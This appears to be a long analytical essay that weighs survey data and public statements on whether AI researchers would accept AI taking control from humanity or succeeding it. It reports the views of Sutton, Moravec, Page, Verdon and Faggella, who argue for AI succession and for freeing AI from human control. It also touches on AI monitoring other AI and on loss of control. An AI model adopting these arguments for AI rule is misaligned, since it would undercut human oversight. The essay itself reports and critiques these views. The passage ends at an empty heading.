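In January 2024, headlines announced a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Some researchers objected that the survey questions had invited that answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought that many of them came from the perspective of people who expect doom, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven,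 a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey raised extinction without specifying how it would happen. Critics also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations that promote effective altruism, the movement that Williams links to support for handover.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the survey for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work, and suspected that those who reply are more often junior researchers or people keen to be heard.

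Grace told the magazine that it matters whether most researchers take extinction seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the later FAQ, she argued that the team had little reason to please its funders because funding for this kind of work had been easy to find. She also said that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. According to the FAQ, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

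That last result is strong evidence against the idea that committed worriers produced the 5 per cent median. Dietterich's objection to the assumption is fair for the five-outcome question, but the extinction questions did not include that assumption, and their medians were 5 and 10 per cent. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. It is also the most serious objection for the question of acceptance, because respondents who imagine different mechanisms are judging different futures.

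If the survey exaggerated researchers' fears, fewer of them would have reason to support handing control to AI out of resignation, but the number of successionists would stay the same.

### One worry instead of a probability

Instead of requesting forecasts, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that the AI Impacts format treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are.

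The survey team collected the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers on AI and related fields. The papers had been submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 to an online archive where researchers post their work, often before formal publication. The team emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries, 77 per cent of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

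The London survey's published response rate is 7.6 per cent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts, when defending its own survey, puts the London rate at 4 per cent by counting only the responses that the London team analysed. The rates for completed questionnaires were about 5 per cent for the London survey and 14 per cent for the AI Impacts survey.

The open question received 3,718 answers, which a researcher sorted by hand into up to three categories each. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and the impact on jobs at 7.1. Existential risk, which included human extinction, received 3.4 per cent. The team saw this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives in the media and in policy.

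Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent for existential risk is an incomplete picture, since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Alignment and control, a separate category, made up 4 per cent of the answers, and human disempowerment made up 1 per cent. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4 per cent, about as many as misinformation. Such totals depend on how the coder groups the answers, though. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together make up nearly 25 per cent.

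This finding is compatible with AI Impacts' median of 5 per cent, because a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else. A researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly flood elections with false information, and might one day end humanity, could easily name the elections. AI Impacts' respondents would probably have answered similarly if asked for a single worry, since 86 per cent were seriously concerned about false information. People answering an open question give the worries that come to mind first, while those answering a probability question are responding to a risk that someone else has raised.

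The format probably explains most of the difference, but the samples also differed. AI Impacts invited authors from highly selective venues, while the London team also reached scientists in other fields who only use AI tools. For the five-outcome question, AI Impacts' respondents had to assume that machines would surpass humans. In the London team's survey, only 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. Among those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not.

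Like the 5 per cent, the 3 per cent cannot show how many researchers would accept AI taking over. Researchers who look forward to AI successors would name some other worry, as would those who find the idea horrifying but absurd. Roughly 1 per cent of respondents were most worried that AI progress might stall, and about as many were most worried that humans might be disempowered. The survey's comparison with the public covers benefits and harms, and it also has no question about AI rule.

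The London team's complaint that forecasts hide diversity of opinion applies more to the headline figure of 5 per cent than to the data behind it. AI Impacts published the full range of answers, from people certain of a good outcome to people who thought disaster more likely than not.

### Company researchers and academics

Few of the people in either survey work at the companies building the most advanced AI. To reach them, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of those interviewed worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, four had previously worked at such a company, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profit organisations.

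The subject was the automation of AI research, which some expect to set off an intelligence explosion, with each AI designing a better one until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The concerns they raised most often were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up in secret. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do such research, ten expected them to keep it for internal use and four expected a public release.

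The 20 out of 25 cannot be generalised to all AI researchers, because people who write about intelligence explosions are more likely than most researchers to find them alarming, or at least plausible. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety.

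In the interviews, academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that automation would lead to explosive growth. This difference in forecasts could make company researchers more willing to settle for a benevolent handover than academics with the same values, because people who expect AI to race ahead within months will probably have less faith in human control.

The large surveys found little sign of a similar divide over catastrophe. AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was at least 5 per cent among researchers in both industry and academia. Karanam found that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in both groups. However, the industry samples included researchers from far more than the leading companies, so the surveys could have missed a distinctive view at OpenAI or Anthropic.

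One professor predicted that once AI could carry out complete research projects, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." The prediction concerns people losing their place in research, which is much narrower than losing control of society. The phrase "by all means" suggests that the professor expected determination from the companies and did not admire it, which a numerical forecast would not have shown. Interviewers can also ask whether a speaker would want to prevent what they predict, and Field and colleagues did ask about possible safeguards. Participants were split on whether governments should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

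### How fast researchers want AI to develop

Only one question in the AI Impacts series comes close to measuring a preference. In 2023, respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, including 5 per cent who chose a much slower one. Another 27 per cent chose the current rate, and 38 per cent chose a faster one, including 16 per cent who chose a much faster one.

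Respondents had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of losing the lead to less careful competitors. Under this assumption, slightly more researchers wanted to speed up than to slow down.

The London survey seems to point the other way. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of its respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent agreed. But someone content with the current speed, or even with a modest acceleration, could also reject "as quickly as possible". The London team also describes a smaller survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 per cent put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This suggests that most of those members would not accept unlimited risk to reach AGI,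 although they could still hope to reach it by a safer route.

Support for slowing down appears stronger in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Field and colleagues cite one signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as saying that automating scientific discovery is one of the company's main priorities and that it plans to build automated researchers that would improve AI further. His two positions are compatible because the statement calls for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, a predicament close to that of the resigned employee in Teslo's essay.

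The statement's 1,171 signatures show that many company employees want the option of slowing down. But the signatories volunteered, and nobody counted the colleagues who read the statement and declined to sign, so there is no percentage to compare with the researchers' 35 per cent.

More than half of the AI researchers in the survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If the same kinds of researchers had answered the same question as in 2023, support for a slowdown would have risen by at least 15 points in three years. That is plausible, given how quickly AI advanced in those years and how many employees signed the July statement. But AI Impacts' respondents had no option to stop, and they chose the speed that would make them most optimistic, which may not be the policy they would vote for. The new figure also comes from a news report,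 not from the survey's own publication. Until someone can compare its sample and exact wording with those of 2023, it is better evidence of unease among researchers in 2026 than of how much their opinions have changed.

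## Surveys that questioned both the public and AI experts

In September 2026, 48 per cent of Americans in Politico's poll chose to pause AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35 per cent of researchers preferred slower progress. Differences in wording and timing could account for the entire 13-point gap. Politico's respondents chose between a pause and continued development, while the researchers, surveyed almost three years earlier, picked the speed that would make them most optimistic.

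A paired survey avoids both problems by asking both groups the same question at about the same time. Any remaining difference comes from the groups themselves or from how the pollster recruited them. However, the two groups can interpret the same words differently. When asked about "AI", a researcher may think of the model she works with, while a member of the public may think of a chatbot or a film. Even so, there is no better evidence on the claim, and few such surveys exist.

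Two teams surveyed both groups within the same few months of 2024. Others took the public's answers from an earlier poll. Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, helped compare 524 machine learning researchers with the Americans who answered Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 national survey. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compares members of the US public with AI influencers, who do not necessarily build AI.

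### How Pew found its experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the larger of the two paired studies. It comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that takes no policy positions. According to the report, no list of American AI experts existed, so Pew compiled one from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS and other research meetings, a finance summit in New York, a healthcare summit, and events on ethics, government and law.

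After removing people who lived abroad, Pew had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Between 14 August and 31 October 2024, 1,013 completed the survey, a response rate of 12 per cent. After the first invitations brought in very few replies, Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation to stress the importance of the topic, and offered a $25 gift card. The new invitation may have appealed most to people who already cared about AI's place in society. AI Impacts had tried to limit this risk with a vaguer invitation.

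For the public survey, Pew questioned 5,410 adults between 12 and 18 August. They came from a panel that Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Pew weighted their answers to match the adult population on age, education, party and other traits. It could not weight the experts' answers this way because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts, so the expert figures describe only the people who replied. Of these, 74 per cent were men, 40 per cent were students, 66 per cent worked at universities or colleges and 21 per cent at private companies.

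The public sample's response rate is about 3 per cent, lower than the experts', counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. But Pew can check the panel against the census and correct the imbalances it finds.

### Hopes differ more than wishes for control

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
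| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| They worry more that government regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |
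| They have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The gap in expected personal benefit is the widest in the table, at 52 points. Part of it reflects uncertainty, since a third of the public were unsure whether AI would help or harm them, against 9 per cent of experts. Among people who gave a view, 36 per cent of the public and 84 per cent of experts expected to benefit, still a gap of 48 points. Conference authors may have expected to do well because demand for their skills was high and nearly all had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public.

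The two groups differ almost as much on work. Seventy-three per cent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. Few people in either group expected AI to improve elections or news. About two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

The public and experts agree about control, but less closely than the nearly identical figures in the table suggest. Only 19 per cent of the public were comfortable with the control they had, and 26 per cent were unsure. Among experts, 38 per cent were comfortable and 4 per cent unsure. Leaving out the unsure, about three-quarters of the public wanted more control, compared with 60 per cent of experts. The question is also about personal matters, such as whether a bank or employer uses AI on someone, so a person's answer doesn't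 show whether they would accept AI government one day.

The two groups differed similarly on regulation. Among experts, 28 per cent worried that the government would go too far in regulating AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Majorities of both groups worried instead that it would not go far enough.

Men were more hopeful than women in both groups, and the difference was larger among experts. Among experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the public, the figures were 22 and 12 per cent. Female experts were also more likely than male experts to want more control over AI (67 per cent to 54 per cent). Men made up about three-quarters of the expert sample, so its averages are closer to their views. This cannot explain the whole gap between experts and the public, because even female experts were more hopeful than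 men in the general population.

### Trusting AI with decisions

Pew asked one question close to the issue of handover: whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them. Among experts, 51 per cent said yes and 33 per cent said no, compared with 13 per cent and 63 per cent of the public. Male experts were again much more likely than female experts to say yes (58 per cent to 30 per cent).

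There are two reasons to be careful about taking a 38-point gap on such a question as strong support for the claim that technologists are more accepting.

The question combines a forecast with a preference. Someone who would happily rely on a trustworthy AI, but expects never to see one, has to answer no. The experts had a higher opinion of AI's abilities than the public did. Among experts, 51 per cent thought the AI of 2024 would do better than professional drivers at transporting people, compared with 19 per cent of the public. For loan decisions, the figures were 41 and 19 per cent. Some of the 38-point gap must come from beliefs about how good AI is or will become, and people with the same values can differ in those beliefs.

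The other is that the question concerns decisions made for the respondent. A person who lets AI choose her investments or medical treatment is delegating her own decisions and can usually take them back. Handover would also bind other people, including those who voted against it.

Pew did ask about one decision in which the state holds power over a person, namely whether AI would do better or worse than the people who decide which prisoners get parole. Twenty per cent of experts and 10 per cent of the public thought AI would do better, while 48 and 49 per cent thought it would do worse. This question too is about competence, and about systems that are now two years old. But the experts' enthusiasm for AI as a driver did not extend to parole decisions, where most of their gap with the public disappeared.

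### Whether AI can have experiences

In Scott Alexander's stories about humanity's replacement, much depended on whether the AIs were conscious. Many people think a future is good only if somebody is there to experience it. Someone who thinks AI can have experiences therefore has one more reason to find succession acceptable, though they could still regard the loss of humanity as a disaster. If technologists were much more likely than the public to think machines can be conscious, this could help produce the claimed gap in acceptance.

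The other paired study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), tested that belief by putting the same questions to AI researchers and American adults between 8 and 30 May 2024. The researchers had published in 2022 at leading machine learning venues. Of the 9,407 invited, 582 (6.2 per cent) took part, for a payment worth $50. The invitation mentioned AI but not consciousness, which should have limited how many people took part because consciousness interested them. The public sample of 825 came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer surveys, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political party.

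Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by a given year. The median researcher said 1 per cent for 2024, 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100, while the median member of the public said 5, 30 and 60 per cent. Other respondents were given a probability and asked by what year it would be reached. For a 50 per cent chance, the median answer was 2050 among both researchers and the public. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer, they found no statistically significant difference between the groups' timelines.

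The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that no AI would ever have subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 25 per cent. The means, which extreme answers affect more, were 29 and 37 per cent. Researchers were somewhat more open to the possibility of AI having subjective experience, but most people in both groups took it seriously. If published researchers are much more willing than the public to accept succession, a stronger belief in machine experience is unlikely to be the main cause.

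The groups disagreed more about what AI could do without subjective experience. Sixty-one per cent of the public thought an AI would need it to be as good a judge as a skilled human, compared with 33 per cent of researchers. For a therapist, the figures were 68 and 43 per cent. This could affect attitudes to handover and succession in opposite ways. People who think only a feeling being can judge fairly will object to rule by an unfeeling AI. Researchers who think fairness requires no feelings will not share that objection, but they might see little value in a civilisation made up only of such AIs.

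### Welfare, rights and freedom from control

Dreksler and colleagues then asked respondents how an AI should be treated if they were confident it had subjective experience. The table gives the share who agreed with each proposal. Each item went to about 230 researchers and 340 members of the public.

| The AI should... | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
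| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% | 43% |
| have "computing rights", such as updates and access to energy | 49% | 35% |
| have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| be free to act without being under the control of others | 33% | 29% |

Of these questions, researchers were more supportive than the public only on legal protection, which suggests that technologists are not generally more willing to make room for AI. They were much less supportive of computing rights, and that difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both groups were divided on whether society should protect the welfare of AIs with subjective experience for their own sake, with 46 per cent of researchers and 43 per cent of the public in favour. About nine in ten in each group would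 protect animals for their own sake.

The item on freeing a conscious AI from control matters most here. Such freedom was opposed by 57 per cent of researchers and 51 per cent of the public. Given the sample sizes, the difference could be due to chance, and researchers' true support for such freedom could be anywhere from about four points higher than the public's to about eleven points lower. That range rules out published researchers being 20 points more willing than the public to free a conscious AI from control, at least if the two samples represent their groups.

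The public sample probably does not represent the public well. Only about one in ten of the Prolific respondents had never used generative AI tools, while three months later two-thirds of the adults in Pew's panel had never used a chatbot. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. People who answer online surveys for money are evidently much more familiar with AI than most Americans, so the study may make researchers and the public look more alike than they are.

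Freedom from control is also different from authority. An AI could be as free as an adult citizen without having any right to decide things for others. Most supporters of handover would presumably have to accept a governing AI that humans don't control, but they might support one that made wise decisions whether or not it felt anything. The item could therefore miss some of them and include people who want AIs to be free but would never let one govern.

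The researchers were more willing than the public to have such systems built. Forty-one per cent of the public agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17 per cent of researchers. More researchers than members of the public agreed that developers should actively try to build it (41 per cent against 27 per cent). Sixty-six per cent of the public wanted governments to regulate such AI immediately, while researchers were split, with 41 per cent for and 40 per cent against. Pew's question about whether regulation would go far enough did not reveal this kind of disagreement, because two people can both fear lax oversight and still disagree about passing a particular law now.

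Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying the researchers who develop the most advanced systems. In their sample, 78 per cent worked in academia and 17 per cent in industry. The comparison includes very few employees of leading AI companies, among whom Teslo and Williams say support for handover is common.

### The London researchers and the British public

In 2024, the University College London survey asked AI researchers questions that British pollsters had put to the public in 2023, and O'Donovan and colleagues compared the two sets of answers. The public figures came from the UK's Office for National Statistics and from a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. The team warns against reading the comparison too precisely, because the researchers came from all over the world, the public respondents were all from the UK, and the surveys were a year apart. It found no substantial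 differences on major issues between researchers based in Britain and the rest.

The results resemble Pew's. Eighty-seven per cent of researchers thought that AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public. Nine per cent of researchers and 28 per cent of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

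The two groups agreed much more closely about harms. Asked to pick possible negative effects from a list, both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The London team had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's and called the agreement on risk surprising.

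Another comparison, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, had similar results. Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 41 per cent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Another 21 per cent of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Sceptics made up fewer than 10 per cent of the scientists and 25 per cent of the public. If the sceptics are people who see high risks and few benefits, then roughly half of each group saw high risks, but more of the scientists also saw high benefits.

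Researchers' views on the data used to train AI depended on where they worked. According to Tech Brew, 25 per cent of industry researchers thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. The five-point gap between industry researchers and the public is small given how much money companies have at stake.

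Pew found a similar split on trust. Sixty per cent of its university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, nearly the same share as among the public, compared with 39 per cent of experts in private business. Most experts in both groups expected AI to have a positive effect on the country (55 per cent at universities and 63 per cent in business), but only 17 per cent of the public did. University experts seem to distrust companies about as much as the public does, but to be more optimistic about the technology. Pew's business experts work at firms of every kind, so the 39 per cent may not reflect views at the companies developing the most advanced AI.

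The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the London survey, lists other disagreements between researchers and the public. They differed over who should be responsible for the safe use of AI, and researchers cared less about explaining AI's outputs. Researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which in studies of technology usually means consulting people about how to use an invention, not whether to create it. If the public would veto a future that the builders would accept, people would have their say only after the system already existed.

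### Why the optimism gap does not settle the question

The paired surveys leave little doubt that AI researchers and conference experts were more optimistic about AI than the public in 2024. The difference appears in the United States and in the comparison with Britain, across different samples and questions. But none of the surveys, by Pew, Dreksler and colleagues, and the London team, asked whether respondents would accept handover or succession.

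Many experts seem to be optimistic about AI as a tool, so their optimism doesn't show whether they would accept AI surpassing humanity. In Pew's survey, 74 per cent of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the next 20 years, but only 25 per cent thought it that likely that AI would think on its own, and 48 per cent thought it unlikely. The public was more inclined to expect independent thought, with 40 per cent calling it extremely or very likely and 22 per cent unlikely. An expert who expects AI to improve diagnoses and reduce tedious work without ever thinking for itself can welcome it and have no opinion about being replaced by it.

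Some supporters of handover are frightened. The resigned employee in Teslo's essay accepts rule by a benevolent AI because he fears extinction, and he might well have told Pew that he was more concerned than excited. People like him would make experts look less optimistic, but would also make them more accepting of handover. So experts could be much more optimistic than the public without being more accepting, and the gap in acceptance could grow even as experts' optimism fell.

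Experts and the public differed on one of the two questions closest to the issue, but not on the other. Pew found that experts were 38 percentage points more likely than the public to expect that they would one day trust AI with important decisions in their own lives. Dreksler and colleagues found that the researchers they surveyed were no more likely than the public to want a conscious AI to be free of others' control. These positions are compatible, since an AI that makes decisions for someone can still be under that person's control, whereas a handover would require people to accept an AI under nobody's control.

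## What prominent technologists have said

The surveys barely covered whether technologists would accept AI rule or succession, but several well-known people in the field have volunteered their views. The claim that AI's builders welcome its takeover rests largely on what these people wrote, said in lectures or told someone at a party. Some of the statements are secondhand, reported by a listener or an opponent who may have remembered them imperfectly.

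### Page and Musk

Larry Page is famous for defending AI succession, though he has never done so in print. Most accounts of his defence go back to *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing Page and Elon Musk argue at a party in California's wine country. By Tegmark's account, Page said that digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution and a desirable one, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk repeatedly asked why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything humans care about. Page called him a "specieist" in reply, and worried more that alarm about AI would delay the good future or prompt the military to take over the technology.

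*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) attributes to Page the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in … cosmic evolution", but the quoted words are Tegmark's summary of what Page said. Musk has also described the argument, in interviews and to his biographer Walter Isaacson, who dates it to a party in 2013. The New York Times dates it to Musk's birthday in July 2015. Neither witness was neutral, since Musk was arguing against Page and had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Still, both describe Page as accepting succession, though Tegmark's summary leaves open whether Page expects humans to survive alongside their successors.

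Musk's position seems to have changed. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system, so the metaphor implies that humanity's job ends once AI is running. Twelve years later, in a remark quoted by Teslo, Musk used the metaphor favorably, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader."

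Musk's comparison of future humans to pet Labradors has a similar history. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on where AI leaders stand, reports that Musk feared this fate in 2015 and accepts it now. Mills describes it as a view he has held for more than a decade. Both accounts can be right, because Musk may have kept the same forecast and stopped objecting to it. The pet and boot loader metaphors also describe different futures. Pets survive under someone else's care, which is disempowerment, whereas a boot loader has no further purpose once it has run, which is closer to succession. Musk has also backed brain-computer links so that humans can keep an advantage, so his remarks do not show a settled wish for humans to be replaced.

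### Arguments for welcoming a successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for succession long before any company could hope to profit from it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued that humans now pass on more through culture than through genes, and that intelligent machines will carry this inheritance further than biological bodies can. He compared the machines to children who help their parents for a while, then leave to make their own way as the parents fade away. In *Robot* (1999) he granted that machines could displace humans from existence rather quickly. The prospect alarmed him less than it did other people because he regarded the machines as humanity's descendants. Moravec thus accepts extinction as well as succession. His comparison is flawed, however, because children don't normally cause their parents' deaths.

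Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on how machines learn from trial and error, made the case in a 2023 lecture in Shanghai titled *AI Succession*. He urged the audience to prepare for succession instead of resisting it, and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable:

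1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can enforce a common decision.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

These four steps support a forecast, but someone could accept them all and still dread the result. Sutton welcomes it because he thinks people can choose to see the successors as their offspring and take pride in them. The first step is the easiest to dispute, because countries have sometimes agreed to restrict dangerous technologies without a world government. If they did so for AI, researchers might never do what the third step predicts.

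Effective accelerationism is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founding notes, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped write in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, describe a universe whose physics favours civilisations that capture more energy and grow more intelligent. Verdon inferred that people should help this process along and rejected any special loyalty to biological life, which amounts to accepting AI succeeding humanity. But the fact that physics favours an outcome doesn't show that people should want it, since physics also favours the decay of every living body. Many who use the movement's label want something else. The investor Marc Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among the patron saints of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but also declared in it that humans will always be the masters of technology.

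Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a condition that the others leave vague. Torres quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government" and decide the future path of life. Faggella therefore accepts that humanity would hand over control and then be succeeded, but only by a system with more moral value than all of humanity combined. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion. By his own account, the guests included company founders and researchers from all the top Western labs. People attend such events out of curiosity as well as conviction, so the guest list shows interest in the idea but not how many guests agreed with it.

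Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena magazine, is the most literary version of this view. Teslo quotes her line that "man evolved to mine the silicon", and Davis, too, calls humans a bootloader. Moravec consoles humans with the thought of having descendants, while Davis suggests that producing them is humanity's purpose. By Teslo's account, she extends this to humanity's extinction. But evolution has no goals, so the purpose has to come from Davis's own values. Davis and Faggella comment on AI but are not known for building it, so their views are weaker evidence of what technologists think than Sutton's or Moravec's.

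| Person | Where the view appeared | First-hand or reported | What the person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) | First-hand | Succession, including extinction |
| Elon Musk | A post in 2014 and later remarks | First-hand | Feared succession in 2014, later called it a success |
| Larry Page | A conversation described in *Life 3.0* (2017) | Reported by Tegmark and Musk | Succession, with humanity's fate unclear |
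| Guillaume Verdon | Founding notes of effective accelerationism (2022) | First-hand | Succession |
| Richard Sutton | Lecture (2023) and interview (2025) | First-hand | Succession by AI or augmented humans |
| Daniel Faggella | Writings on the "worthy successor" | First-hand, quoted by Torres | Handover and succession, if the AI is worthy |
| Ginevra Davis | *The Silicon Man* | First-hand, quoted by Teslo | Succession, including extinction |

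Torres argues that such views are closer to the mainstream of Silicon Valley than to its fringe, since some of its most powerful people hold them. Torres also warns that a technologist who opposes "human extinction" may count digital descendants as part of humanity, and so could be content for the human species to die out if something replaced it. This is a good reason to ask people what they mean by "humanity", but it doesn't show that most of those who say they oppose extinction define it that way.

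Some of Torres's examples are also weaker than they look. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and enjoyed existence. But Yudkowsky is one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) he and Nate Soares call for an international ban. His answer assumes that the sacrifice would succeed, whereas he expects a real attempt to kill everyone without creating such beings. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for some time and then said yes. He added that he wants technology to transform the human body but would rather keep his own than become a computer program. Torres concedes that Thiel does not appear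 to support replacing people with separate AIs.

### Technologists who want humans in charge

Other technologists reject both handover and succession, including some of those responsible for making advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic has disavowed the "silent consensus" that Dean Ball described. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, has described how humans might stay in charge. He wants AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and the well-aligned ones to stay far enough ahead to prevent misaligned ones from becoming able to endanger the world. But he thinks that on the present course this will fail and humans will quickly lose control. In a survey, he would count both as an opponent of handover and as someone who expects disempowerment if nothing changes. His plan would need some cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that he does not know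 a good way to set one.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 public appeal from inside the companies, bears on that cap. It requests tools to slow the whole industry down together and has 1,386 signatures, up from 1,171 at an earlier count. Signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. The appeal cites the risk that AI research will automate itself and speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." If the tools worked, Sutton's first step would no longer hold.

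Those who added comments gave different reasons for signing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow a deadly race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly so that everyone would know others also saw a possible need for coordination. Zhao warned that a badly run effort could make things worse.

People could sign the appeal without opposing handover. The signatories fear a loss of control that nobody chose, to systems that nobody understands, and supporters of handover have good reason to fear that too. If the tools provided five more years, one signatory might want to use them to develop permanent methods of human control, while another might want to use them to test the AI that is to take over. Their disagreement would surface only at the end of the five years. The appeal is therefore good evidence that many insiders, including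 some at the top of the companies running the race, dislike its speed, but it is almost no evidence about where they want it to end.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

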